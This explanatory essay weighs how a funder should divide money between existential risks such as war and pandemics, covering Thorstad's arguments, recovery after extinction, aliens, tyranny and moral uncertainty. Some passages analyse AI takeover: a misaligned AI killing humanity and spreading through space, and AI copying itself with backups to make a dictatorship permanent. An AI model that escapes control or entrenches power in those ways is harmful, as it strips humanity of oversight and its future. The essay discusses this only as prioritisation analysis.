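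In the extreme case, preventing a war could do more harm than good. Trammell compares the risk of war in such a case to a fuse that turns off the lights before the house burns down. Suppose the violent world's future is worth −30, because it contains more suffering than happiness. The average future is still worth 61, but a world saved from war is worth −3.2 on average.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) applies the same reasoning to existential risk as a whole. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it survives, a well-run world achieves 19% of the value of the best feasible future and a badly run world achieves 1%, so the average is 10%. The risk of an existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one. When an intervention prevents a catastrophe, there is therefore a 95% chance that the world it saves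 is badly run, and that world can be expected to achieve only 1.9% of the value of the best feasible future. Reducing existential risk would then be worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggests.

This alone gives a funder no reason to move money between risks. If war and pandemics were both 19 times as likely in badly run worlds, the discount would apply equally to both, and a one-point reduction in either risk would still be equally valuable. The funder should move money only if some risks are more concentrated in badly run worlds than others.

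### How long a rescued world lasts

A world that needed saving may also face more danger later. Its expected future would then be shorter, even if each century were as good as a century in other worlds.

The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, built on a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show how later danger affects the value of a rescue. In the simplest version, which Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* also uses, each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

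v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Surviving this century secures v now and the same prospects again from the next century onward, which together are worth v/r. If a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, it removes f × r of risk, so its value is

f × r × v/r = fv.

Halving the risk is therefore worth half the value of one century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A one-point reduction is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%, because the rescued world has a longer expected future.

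*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on cutting biological risk by 1%. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's most favorable estimate of the cost is 12.5 cents per year of human life gained, assuming that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. If total risk is 20% per century and the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250.

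That matters a lot to someone comparing biosecurity with bed nets, but much less to someone comparing it with preventing war. In Thorstad's model, a world saved from a pandemic and a world saved from a war face the same later risk, so both rescues lose value in the same proportion. Their relative value changes only if having needed one of the rescues is a sign of greater danger to come. A note in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* suggests that needing a rescue often is such a sign, because most preventable catastrophes are in worlds where the yearly risk is high.

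Suppose that all centuries are equally good in the peaceful and violent worlds, but that from the next century on, total risk is 5% per century in the peaceful world and 25% in the violent one. Saving the peaceful world is then worth 20v and saving the violent one 4v. This is the same five-to-one ratio as between 100 and 20, so a point off A is again worth 0.48 points off B, even if the funder thinks life in a violent world would be no worse. If violent futures were a fifth as long and each century in them were a fifth as good, that figure would fall to 0.33, and A's share under square-root returns would fall to 15%.

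One reply to Thorstad is that nobody knows how high later risk will be, and the lower estimates contribute most to humanity's expected lifespan. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought a risk estimate of 0.1% a year, associated with Nicholas Stern, was at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years at 0.1% a year and about 10,000 years at 0.01%. If both estimates are equally credible, the average is 5,500 years, the same as for a yearly risk of about 0.018%.

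This reply works well for a danger such as an asteroid, which is equally likely on either estimate. It works less well for a danger that is part of the persistent risk. Such a catastrophe is ten times as likely in the high-risk world, so ten out of eleven rescues happen there, and the average rescue gains only about 1,800 years. Uncertainty about later risk therefore raises the value of both kinds of rescue, but raises the value of deflecting the asteroid about three times as much.

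### If the danger is temporary

Many people who consider existential risk high also expect it to fall sharply if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. *High risk, low reward* calculates how this hypothesis affects the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. If the risk stays at 20% per century forever, the cut is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk drops to 0.1% after two centuries, the cut is worth 16 centuries, but it is worth only 2.8 if the drop comes after ten centuries and 0.4 if it comes after twenty. A high value also requires the later risk to be very low. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 1%, the cut is worth only 1.6 centuries.

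Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

A temporary danger also changes how a one-point reduction in A compares with a one-point reduction in B. Suppose that after this century the world faces some further dangerous centuries, each with a 5% risk if the world is peaceful and a 25% risk if it is violent. The world then becomes safe for so long that the dangerous centuries add little to its total value. The next table shows the results.

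| Further dangerous centuries | A point off A, in points off B | Best use of the money, constant returns | A's share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | All on A | 61% |
| 1 | 0.89 | All on A | 55% |
| 2 | 0.79 | All on B, by a hair | 49% |
| 5 | 0.57 | All on B | 34% |
| 10 | 0.39 | All on B | 19% |

If safety comes soon, a rescued violent world has almost as good a chance of reaching it as a peaceful one, so the discount nearly disappears. If safety takes ten centuries, few violent worlds reach it, and the discount is larger than under permanent danger. (The table assumes that a safe century is equally good in both worlds.)

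Thorstad doubts that safety will come soon. Ord and others hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so merging one of them into a world government would make its leaders responsible for at most twenty times as many people. He argues that this increase is far too small to explain a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude.

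Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, as people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the largest risks come from new technology and only indirectly from consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. He adds that the model describes what societies would do if they divided their resources in the best way, whereas each country would rather let others pay for global safety.

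These doubts seem strongest for the violent world. Sharing the cost of safety requires countries to cooperate, and they will probably cooperate less in a world at constant risk of war. If peaceful worlds eventually become safe and violent worlds never do, a point off A is worth only about 0.29 points off B. The time of perils hypothesis therefore restores the value of preventing war only if violent worlds also become safe fairly soon.

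### Accidents, bunkers and changes of character

A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* objected that many catastrophes would be accidents. A false alarm that nearly starts a nuclear war is little evidence of how violent people are. Trammell answered that as long as some of an organisation's work targets deliberate attacks, the worlds it saves will still tend to be more violent than average. But he conceded that preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids may not differ much in practice.

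In the two-world example, suppose half of risk A comes from accidents that are equally likely in both worlds. The average world saved from war is then worth 56 instead of 36.5, and a point off A is worth 0.74 points off B. That is still just low enough to send all the money to B under constant returns. If accidents made up more than about 62% of the risk, the money would stay with A. (Accidents may themselves be more common in violent worlds, which keep more missiles ready to launch.)

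Programmes against war deserve different discounts, and a funder can also choose those that save better worlds. Safer launch procedures mostly prevent accidents, so they may deserve no discount. Bunkers full of canned food, which Trammell considers, save the world only after a war has destroyed most of it, so they probably deserve a larger discount than diplomacy. He is more hopeful about efforts to make people care about a wider circle of beings. Such efforts reduce the risk of war only if they make people more compassionate, which would also improve the surviving world.

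Another commenter argued that if people nearly started a war today, that would be weak evidence about how they'll behave in a thousand years, because culture, institutions and perhaps even biology will have changed by then. The commenter also worried that giving Trammell's argument too much weight would be like letting a child keep a gun because any accident would only show that the child was always going to be reckless. Trammell accepted that this was a good argument against relying on his war example, but maintained that his general point could still hold because of other facts, such as facts about technology.

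Such changes might make the violent world's future worth much more than 20. Under constant returns, A gets the whole budget again once that future is worth more than about 64. To be worth that much, a violent world that survives would need at least a 55% chance of becoming as good as a peaceful one. That is plausible over thousands of years, but the world also has to survive that long, so the case for optimism about human nature depends partly on how dangerous those centuries are.

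The commenter doubted that facts about technology could support Trammell's argument, because how well people use technology also depends on psychology. Forethought has since given an example that avoids this problem but suggests the opposite conclusion. Nobody knows how much capability a perfect algorithm could get out of a given amount of computing. If it could get a great deal, AI may become dangerous faster, which makes a takeover more likely. But each unit of computing could then also produce more of whatever is valuable, so worlds saved from an AI takeover might have better futures than average. Forethought thinks the link between high risk and bad management is probably stronger, but considers this debatable.

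The most general objection is that the long-run value of the future depends mainly on facts that hold in all possible worlds. One commenter suggested that agents usually seek what makes them happier, that pleasure is probably no harder to create than pain, and that both are true whichever catastrophe humanity avoids. If so, the peaceful and violent worlds might be worth 100 and 95, and reducing A by one point would be worth as much as reducing B by 0.97 points. Trammell agreed that a full analysis might well support this view. But he thought that until someone has done one, people should study the question instead of assuming the answer, unless they are very confident or believe that an existential catastrophe is near.

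### Whether the estimates are too uncertain to use

Lukas Gloor wrote in a 2022 comment on *Which World Gets Saved* that he often used this kind of reasoning to compare projects but wasn't sure he had ever reached a useful conclusion with it. Another commenter guessed that careful analysis would favor work on AI over work on nuclear war, but doubted that anyone should spend more than a few days on it. The analysis would soon run into questions such as whether a society recovering from a biological attack would be better or worse placed to build a great future.

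Uncertainty alone doesn't justify treating all points as equal. A funder who thinks a point off A might be worth between 0.2 and 1 points off B should still apply some discount. Equal treatment makes sense if the errors could go either way, so that a point off A is as likely to be worth 1.5 points off B as 0.5. Forethought's example about computing makes equal treatment a reasonable starting point for AI, where high risk could signal either a bad future or a very good one. For deliberate war, nobody in this discussion has given a comparable reason to expect the rescued worlds to be better than average, so some discount seems justified, though its size is a guess.

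A funder can get the same answer by considering every world as by imagining only those where its own contribution is decisive. Gloor also wondered whether there was something "a bit fishy" about the narrower approach. A peace programme that takes one point off A overall takes about 0.29 points off the risk in the peaceful world and 2.65 in the violent one. Weighting each reduction by the world's probability and value gives a gain of 0.365, compared with 0.76 for taking one point off B, so the ratio is again 0.48. The two methods agree because the worlds where the programme makes no difference add nothing to the total.

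### What a funder's own choice reveals

It is also unclear whether a funder should count its own choice as evidence about the world. A decision to prevent war, for example, may be a sign that the world contains many people who care about peace. Under causal decision theory this evidence is irrelevant, because actions are ranked only by what they bring about. Evidential decision theory includes it, ranking each action by how good the funder should expect the world to be given that it chose that action.

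Trammell describes how the two theories could disagree. Suppose again that the violent world's future is worth −30, so that taking a point off A lowers the expected value of the future by about 0.03. A causal decision theorist would not do this. But suppose funders choose peace work slightly more often in peaceful worlds, so that choosing it raises the funder's probability of being in one from 70% to 71%. That increases the expected value of the future by about 1.2, far more than the loss, so an evidential decision theorist would go ahead.

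A commenter similarly suggested that choosing to restrain malicious people is evidence that others will restrain them later. Trammell declined to say what should count as evidence, for fear of starting a long debate about decision theory. But even for an evidential decision theorist, the effect on the budget may be small. Paying to prevent pandemics is also evidence that people look after one another. If it is as strong as the evidence from paying to prevent war, it favors neither choice and doesn't change how the money should be divided.

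## Whether the catastrophes avoided are equally bad

The value of preventing a catastrophe depends on how good the saved world would be and on what would have happened otherwise. If a pandemic killed every person, most animals would survive, and another intelligent species might eventually evolve. If an AI killed every person, it might use the resources that such a species would have needed. Both are existential catastrophes, but the second could be the greater loss.

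The loss from a catastrophe is

loss = value of the future without it − value of what follows it.

The calculations so far have assumed that what follows a catastrophe has a value of zero. The loss is smaller if what follows has some value, and larger if it is worse than nothing. This section always sets the value of the future at 100 if the catastrophe is avoided, which leaves aside the argument that worlds saved from war have poorer futures than others.

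### If animals survive

The simplest aftermath is a dead planet. Nothing on Earth remains to enjoy or create anything, so the loss is the full 100 unless somebody elsewhere uses the resources. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written online discussion, the researcher Michael St Jules noted that other animals' lives may be bad on average. If so, the loss might be slightly smaller, because a dead planet would end some suffering. But that suffering is small compared with a future spread over many stars, and people who survived might one day find ways to relieve it.

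Most disasters would leave some life on Earth. *X-risks to all life v. to humans* (Harling, 2020) argued that people should estimate how likely an event is to stop any intelligent life on Earth from achieving a great future, rather than how likely it is to end humanity, as they had been doing. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pathogen that wipes out humans and spares other species, and a 0.01% chance of an asteroid that also kills every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. If intelligence would fail to evolve again in 70% of cases after the pathogen and 95% after the asteroid, the chances of losing intelligent life permanently are 0.7% and 0.0095%. The pathogen is then about 74 times as important as the asteroid, rather than the 100 times implied by the chances of human extinction alone.

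Harling originally considered disasters that killed 99% of people. A commenter objected that this would leave 78 million survivors, more than the population of the Roman Empire, who would still know about crop rotation and could live for a while on what civilisation had left behind. Harling agreed that 99% was probably too low. The comparison therefore matters only for catastrophes that kill everyone or almost everyone.

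After human extinction, any recovery of the loss would depend first on whether another intelligent species evolved. Humans evolved about 65 million years after an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and a disease that affected only humans would leave chimpanzees and other apes, a much better starting point than the small mammals that survived the asteroid. But in Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubted that evolution tends to produce a technological culture in which each generation builds on the last, which is what makes humans unusual. If he is right, a pandemic that killed only humans could permanently end intelligent life on Earth. The fact that intelligence evolved once is weak evidence against him, because anyone considering the question must live on a planet where it evolved, however unlikely that was.

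Earth may also become uninhabitable before another intelligent species evolves. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a post discussed below, cites estimates that Earth will stay habitable for another one to two billion years. A commenter on *Not all x-risk is the same*, a post that sorts catastrophes by what they leave alive, estimated that a brighter Sun will make the planet much less habitable in about 500 million years, and wondered whether a new species would find enough fossil fuel to industrialize.

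The new species would also have to do something good with its future. Another commenter on that post thought intelligent mammals would probably develop values within the human range, since mammals already feel empathy and would have to become more cooperative to build a civilisation. Other animals might become clever and cooperative without much empathy. Chickens, for example, feel empathy for their chicks, but perhaps not for other chickens.

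*Not all x-risk is the same* combines guesses about all this into a rough calculation. It assumes that somebody could make good use of the universe for 100 billion years, that another species on Earth would need half a billion years to reach human intelligence, and that its future would be 70% as good per year as humanity's. Aliens would take 50 billion years to appear and do 20% as well. On these figures, about 70 of the 100 units of value would remain if only humans died, and 10 if all life on Earth died. The losses are then 30 and 90, or 100 if the catastrophe also sterilised the rest of the universe. (The post gives 95 for the middle case, but its own inputs imply 90.)

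The low figure of 30 depends mostly on assuming that intelligence is certain to evolve again. If the chance is only 50%, and aliens use the resources as before if it doesn't, the value left is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10, or 40. The loss from human extinction then doubles to 60. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves similarly thinks that human extinction would plausibly be an enormous loss even from an impartial point of view, and even if other species survived, because humans are special among the species now on Earth.

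Suppose that, in the $100 million example, the war (risk A) would leave Earth too damaged for intelligence to return, while 40% of the value lost to the pandemic (risk B) would eventually be recovered. Reducing B by one point is then worth as much as reducing A by 0.6 points. Spending the whole budget on B reduces B by 0.8 points, which is worth as much as reducing A by 0.48 points, while spending it all on A reduces A by a full point. With constant returns, the whole budget still goes to A. With square-root returns, A's share rises from 61% to 81%. The next table varies the assumptions.

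| Value left after A | Value left after B | A point off A, in points off B | Best use of the money, constant returns | A's share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | All on A | 61% |
| 0 | 40 | 1.67 | All on A | 81% |
| 10 | 40 | 1.50 | All on A | 78% |
| 40 | 40 | 1.00 | All on A | 61% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.80 | Any split | 50% |
| 40 | 0 | 0.60 | All on B | 36% |

Like the discounts for bad or short futures, recovery changes how money should be divided only if it is greater after one catastrophe than after the other.

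### If other civilisations use the stars

Maxime Riché has proposed a more drastic discount, in a series of posts that begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. Its premises are that other civilisations would take most of the resources in space that humanity would otherwise have used, and that they would do about as much good with them. Riché's best guess is that they would take 84% of these resources. A somewhat cautious guess is that they would do 90% as much good as humanity with each unit. Together, these guesses imply that other civilisations would replace about 75% of the value lost if humanity never spread into space.

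Suppose that if humanity spreads, its descendants are equally likely to use their stars well, for a value of 200, or to waste them, for a value of zero, so the average is 100. If humanity dies out first, other civilisations replace 75 of this, and the loss from extinction is 25. Raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.25 units of value, instead of the 1 unit it would add if no other civilisation replaced humanity.

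Work to improve what humanity's descendants do keeps its full value. Moving one point of probability from the wasteful future to the good one still adds 2 units, because humanity's descendants hold the same stars in both cases and nobody else can use them. Per point, this work was twice as valuable as preventing extinction and is now eight times as valuable. The wasteful future is also now worse than extinction, because it takes stars that others would have used well. A misaligned AI that spreads through space and creates nothing of value causes a loss of 100 units, four times the loss from a pandemic that ends humanity and leaves the stars to others.

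If the war and the pandemic would both end in extinction, Riché's hypothesis is a reason to move money from preventing them to making AI safe, provided that the AI would otherwise spread. It isn't a reason to move money between preventing the war and preventing the pandemic.

The evidence for the first premise comes from *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* and depends on a choice of decision theory. If the universe is large enough, it contains exact copies of everyone now alive, and an evidential decision theorist treats a choice as evidence of what those copies choose. There are more copies in universes where civilisations are common, so those universes count for more in the decision. In them, other civilisations are usually close enough to take over humanity's share of resources. For a causal decision theorist, the copies don't matter, and a choice has its largest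 effects if humanity is alone and could have everything within reach. In that case, nobody else would use the resources if humanity died out. The post itself describes its premise as mostly incorrect for someone who reasons purely causally.

The 84% figure for evidential reasoners comes from simulations published in 2022. A 2019 model gives a more cautious figure of 64%. In that model, humanity would get about 5% of the resources within its reach. If humanity didn't exist, others would take 64% of that share and the remaining 36% would go unused. Using 64% instead of 84% lowers the share of value replaced to about 58%, so preventing extinction keeps 42% of its worth instead of 25%.

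The post also argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should mostly follow evidential decision theory, because an evidential reasoner with countless copies seems to have far more influence. It describes this argument as not fully rigorous. The argument is hard to accept, because any theory could dominate in the same way if it implied large enough stakes. A funder who finds causal reasoning more plausible therefore has little reason to apply the discount.

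For the second premise, *The Convergent Path to the Stars* describes a series of contests that the founders of any spacefaring civilisation must have won. Their form of life had to arise early, probably from carbon and water, and on a planet with a stable climate. Their species had to dominate that planet, and their region, country and company had to outcompete rivals. Winners of the same contests may resemble each other. But most of this evidence is about abilities, such as large brains and learning from others, rather than how the winners treat anyone else. Humans won all these contests and still disagree deeply about what is good. The post states that it leaves out the arguments against its claim.

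Riché relies more on ignorance. If nobody can tell whether humanity's descendants would do better or worse than aliens, the best guess is that they would do equally well. In Tremlett's symposium, the philanthropic adviser Tyler John objected that he can influence what humanity does but not what aliens do. Riché replied that the premise is about the average value of each future, and the averages can be equal even if people can change only one of the futures. William MacAskill, also taking part, extended the objection by arguing that if people today could make humanity's future much better or much worse, it is arbitrary to assume that the average alien future matches the one humanity happens to be heading for.

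MacAskill's point affects how resources should be divided. Suppose other civilisations would still contribute 75 if humanity died out, but the value of humanity's own future rose by 10%, from 100 to 110. The loss from extinction would then rise by 40%, from 25 to 35. If Riché is right, preventing extinction and improving the future are therefore strong complements, and a community that succeeds at improving the future should put more money back into preventing extinction. MacAskill also asked whether the hypothesis could lower the value of preventing extinction by more than a factor of ten, and Riché agreed that, on present knowledge, it could not.

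### If AI replaces humanity

An AI takeover that killed every human would still leave intelligent AIs. MacAskill therefore distinguished human extinction from "total extinction", in which no intelligent life that began on Earth survives. Such a takeover would cause human extinction but not total extinction, so its loss may be less than 100 if AIs can have good lives or do valuable things.

In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that there would be many conscious AIs after a takeover. Another participant, finm, supported this by arguing that consciousness looks fairly easy to produce. Octopuses seem smarter than chickens, even though their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either the worm wasn't conscious and consciousness evolved at least twice, or it was conscious and wiring together about a thousand nerves may be enough.

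Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, expected that a single AI would take over and that it would be neither conscious nor interested in anything humans value. He pointed out that AIs share no biology or evolutionary history with us. The octopus example only partly answers this point, because octopuses still have nerves and had to survive in the same sort of world as other animals. David Manheim added that designers have reason to build AIs without consciousness, because such AIs are likely to be simpler and more useful, and that nobody knows how to create consciousness on purpose.

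Even if the AIs were conscious, their future might be worth little. A system that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would create conscious minds only if they helped with the calculation, and it would have no reason to make them happy. For its future to be as good as humanity's, it would probably have to care about what is good, and misaligned AIs are by definition not what their makers intended. (A commenter on *Not all x-risk is the same* took a more hopeful view, that even an AI that destroyed humanity would carry on some human thoughts and values.)

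How bad an AI takeover is compared with another catastrophe also depends on what would follow that catastrophe. Suppose a funder values humanity's future at 100 and thinks an AI-run future is equally likely to be worth zero or 30, for an average of 15. The loss from a takeover is then 85. The loss from human extinction in a pandemic is 100 if nothing would replace humanity, but 60 if animals or aliens would recover 40. If they would, cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point is worth as much as cutting the risk of the pandemic by about 1.4 points. On Riché's figures, an AI that used all the stars humanity would have used would need to create at least 75 units of value to be no worse than extinction.

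MacAskill pointed out that people could also try to make AI-run futures better, so that even a takeover that killed everyone would leave something good behind. If $100 million raised the average value of such a future from 15 to 20, and a takeover had a 10% chance, the gain would be 0.5 units. Reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point would gain 0.85 units. Almost nobody works on improving AI-run futures, so the early returns could be high, but it is hard to know how to influence an AI that has already escaped control.

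### If people survive under tyranny or in misery

A permanent tyranny would leave people alive but waste most of what they could have achieved. An existential catastrophe need only destroy most of humanity's potential. If that potential is worth 100 units, the term covers both a regime that leaves nothing of value and one that leaves 40 units. Counting each as one catastrophe treats a loss of 60 units as if it were a loss of 100. A regime that left 60 units would not count as an existential catastrophe, although preventing it would be worth two thirds as much as preventing the one that leaves 40.

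*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that advanced AI could make a dictatorship permanent, although the fall of past dictatorships suggests that the loss would be temporary. An AI set to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly and keep backups in many places, so that its goals were never lost or changed. Even a dictator who first secured only ten years in power might use them to secure twenty more, and so last until such an AI existed.

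A future full of suffering would be worth less than nothing, so the loss could exceed 100. If one in ten catastrophes of a certain kind led to a future worth −500 and the rest to one worth nothing, the average loss would be 150. In Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John suggested that such outcomes are unlikely because humanity's descendants would probably spend very little of their energy on causing suffering. But he worried that the worst futures might be worse than the best ones are good. Even a small probability of a very bad future could then matter, though how much depends on a moral judgement about suffering and happiness.

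### The assumption behind a single currency

If catastrophes can leave 40 units of value, or 15, or −500, then counting them all in points needs some defence. The usual defence is the assumption behind maxipok, that likely futures are either near-worthless or near-best. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. In their version, the difference that humanity and its descendants make to the universe will almost certainly be close to zero or close to one very high value, and nothing people do can produce anything in between. If Dichotomy is true, every catastrophe destroys about the same amount of value.

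Riché's hypothesis would already break this pattern. In the example with other civilisations, using the stars well adds 125 (200 minus the 75 that others would have created), extinction changes nothing, and wasting the stars subtracts 75.

Bostrom defended Dichotomy by suggesting that many good enough civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. A society that achieved even 1% of what is possible might eventually achieve 90%, much as a planet's gravity either captures a passing object or lets it escape. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded.

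They also consider an economic version of Bostrom's argument. People run out of things to buy for themselves, so in a very rich future even those with only a weak wish to do good could spend most of their money on it. But some selfish wants have no limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others might spend their fortunes on mistaken ideals, such as building endless temples to their god.

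Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling. If a hundred billion happy and free people lived at peace on a restored Earth, most of us would not accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that such a world is already close to the best possible. If the ceiling is that low, most futures in which humanity survives might come close to it.

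But suffering seems to have no matching floor. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so the worst future could be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the ceiling is above it. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that even a one-in-10²² chance of such a future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepts a ceiling without a floor should therefore worry more about hells than about extinction, and has no reason to treat all catastrophes alike.

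The last defence assumes that the best uses of resources are at least a thousand times as good as almost all others. Any future that didn't find and pursue them would then be worth almost nothing compared with one that did. There is some evidence that experiences vary this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next, though twice is far less than a thousand times. But people's sense of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

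Their best argument against Dichotomy works even if that factor is right. Different groups may end up controlling different stars, and only some may use their stars in the best way. If those groups hold 30% of the resources and everyone else creates almost nothing, the future is worth 30% of the best possible one. Raising their share to 31% would make it slightly better without preventing any catastrophe. But this argument holds only if power stays divided. If a single AI or government took everything, as Colbourn expects, the outcome could be much closer to all or nothing.

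MacAskill and Assadi add that people should be unsure about all these questions, and that an average of all-or-nothing views and gradual views is gradual. A defender of the all-or-nothing views could answer that they deserve more weight because more is at stake if they are true. But by that reasoning, a view on which the best futures are a hundred thousand times better than the rest would deserve even more weight, and a view on which they are ten billion times better would outweigh both.

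### Whether smaller improvements last

Funders might still have reason to count only catastrophes if nothing else has permanent effects. Mogensen raised this worry in Tremlett's symposium, ten months before *Beyond Existential Risk* appeared. He said extinction lasts forever, whereas better values and institutions may disappear over time unless something fixes them in place. MacAskill replied that something probably would, because AI could enforce laws indefinitely and groups that settled distant stars could easily defend them. He thought this was quite a bit more likely to happen this century than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, but he hadn't thought about it much.

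If Mogensen's worry is right, it supports a narrower rule than Bostrom's, under which a funder should prevent only the extinction of both humanity and everything descended from it. As MacAskill and Assadi point out, this rule would not support work on AI alignment, because a civilisation of AIs would still descend from humanity.

A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, raised a different objection, that the main problem with maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe is that nobody knows how. Slowing AI development might reduce the risk, but so might pressing on in the hope of making AI safe before less careful people build it. This is a fair complaint about existential risk work, but it applies at least as strongly to Forethought's alternative. That alternative includes improving the values and laws that AI might make permanent, and the effects of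 such improvements are even harder to predict.

In the running example, spending the $100 million on risk A raises the chance of surviving both risks from 88.2% to 89.18%. The money would do as much good if it left both risks unchanged but made every surviving future about 1.1% better (0.98 divided by 88.2). That improvement is small, but it would have to last as long as civilisation does. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long, and did no good otherwise, it would have to be about 11% to match spending the money on risk A.

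## Moral disagreement and outcomes that cannot be ranked

Two people can agree on every fact about a war that ends in permanent tyranny and a pandemic that kills everyone, and still disagree about which is worse. The answer depends partly on whose lives count and on how suffering weighs against happiness. Different moral views therefore imply different answers about how much reduction in one risk is worth a given reduction in the other. A funder who is unsure which view is right still has to divide the budget.

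### Four exchange rates for the same two risks

Suppose the world war (risk A) would leave the survivors and all their descendants under one cruel regime, and the natural pandemic (risk B) would kill everyone and leave nothing of value. A good future contains 105 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, while the future under the regime contains 60 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. As before, $100 million reduces risk A by 1.0 point or risk B by 0.8 points.

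Someone who counts all future lives, and gives happiness and suffering equal weight, values the good future at 100, the regime at 40 and extinction at zero. The regime is then a loss of 60 and extinction a loss of 100, as in the earlier tyranny example, so reducing the risk of the regime (A) by one percentage point is worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction (B) by 0.6 points.

Many people reject the idea that creating extra happy people makes the world better. Person-affecting views judge outcomes by how they affect people who will exist anyway, and one version counts only people alive now. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated how many years of life these people would lose to extinction. The world then had 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so each person would lose about 32.5 years,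 for a total of 247 billion years. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project costing $1 billion a year that would reduce this risk to 0.99%. The mean cost was about $9,200 per year of life saved. This is far less cost-effective than the best global health charities, but more cost-effective than much of the healthcare spending in rich countries.

Reducing existential risk can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) describes a similar result by Clatterbuck's colleague Laura Duffy, who counted only the next three generations. Duffy found that existential risk work was roughly as cost-effective as malaria nets if $1 billion reduced the risk by less than 1.5 basis points, and 10 to 50 times as cost-effective if it reduced the risk by many more basis points.

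If the regime made each remaining year of life a quarter less good, people alive now would lose the equivalent of 62 billion years, compared with 247 billion from extinction. Reducing A by one point would then be worth only as much as reducing B by 0.25 points. The date of a catastrophe also matters on this view, because many of the people who count will have died before a distant one arrives. Smaller disasters matter too. A commenter on Lewis's post noted that work against extinction also prevents catastrophes that humanity would survive, which are much more likely, and thought this might make the work ten times as valuable. If so, the exchange rate between A and B would depend mostly on ordinary wars and pandemics.

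A wider person-affecting view also counts future people who will exist either way, and this reverses the ranking. The loss from extinction is still 247 billion years, because later generations would never exist to lose anything. Under the regime, later generations exist but have worse lives than they would have had. If each has 7.6 billion people who live 70.5 years, each generation loses the equivalent of 134 billion years. The regime has done more harm than extinction by the second later generation, and 5.7 times as much by the tenth.

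Carl Shulman pointed out that almost any large action changes who meets whom and when they have children, so no particular person not yet conceived is certain to exist. This is a difficulty for the view, because applying it then means comparing whole populations, or whoever fills the same place in each, which moves it away from the idea of harm to particular people.

A suffering-focused view gives priority to preventing misery. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the good future is worth 55 (105 − 50) and the regime −140 (60 − 200). Compared with the good future, the regime is a loss of 195 and extinction a loss of 55, so a point off A is worth about 3.5 points off B. At a weight of 21, the good future is worth nothing, and on this view there is no reason to prevent extinction. At higher weights extinction is an improvement, unless survivors would go on to relieve enough suffering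 among animals.

| Moral view | A point off A, in points off B | Best use of the money, constant returns | A's share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future lives count | 0.60 | All on B | 36% |
| Only people alive now count | 0.25 | All on B | 9% |
| People who exist either way count (ten later generations) | 5.7 | All on A | 98% |
| Suffering counts tenfold | 3.5 | All on A | 95% |

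Each moral view implies a fixed rate for trading reductions in one risk against reductions in another, so if returns to spending are constant, no single view gives the funder a reason to split resources between risks. A moral reason to split them has to come from how the funder combines the views.

### One blended rate

Suppose the funder has 60% credence, or confidence, in the view that counts all future lives, and 40% in the suffering-focused view. One approach treats this like any other uncertainty and maximises expected moral value, which philosophers call expected choiceworthiness. The funder multiplies each view's valuation by the credence in that view and adds the results. The regime then counts as a loss of 114 units (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 195) and extinction as a loss of 82 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 55). Reducing A by one point is worth as much as reducing B by 1.39 points, and A gets the whole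 budget.

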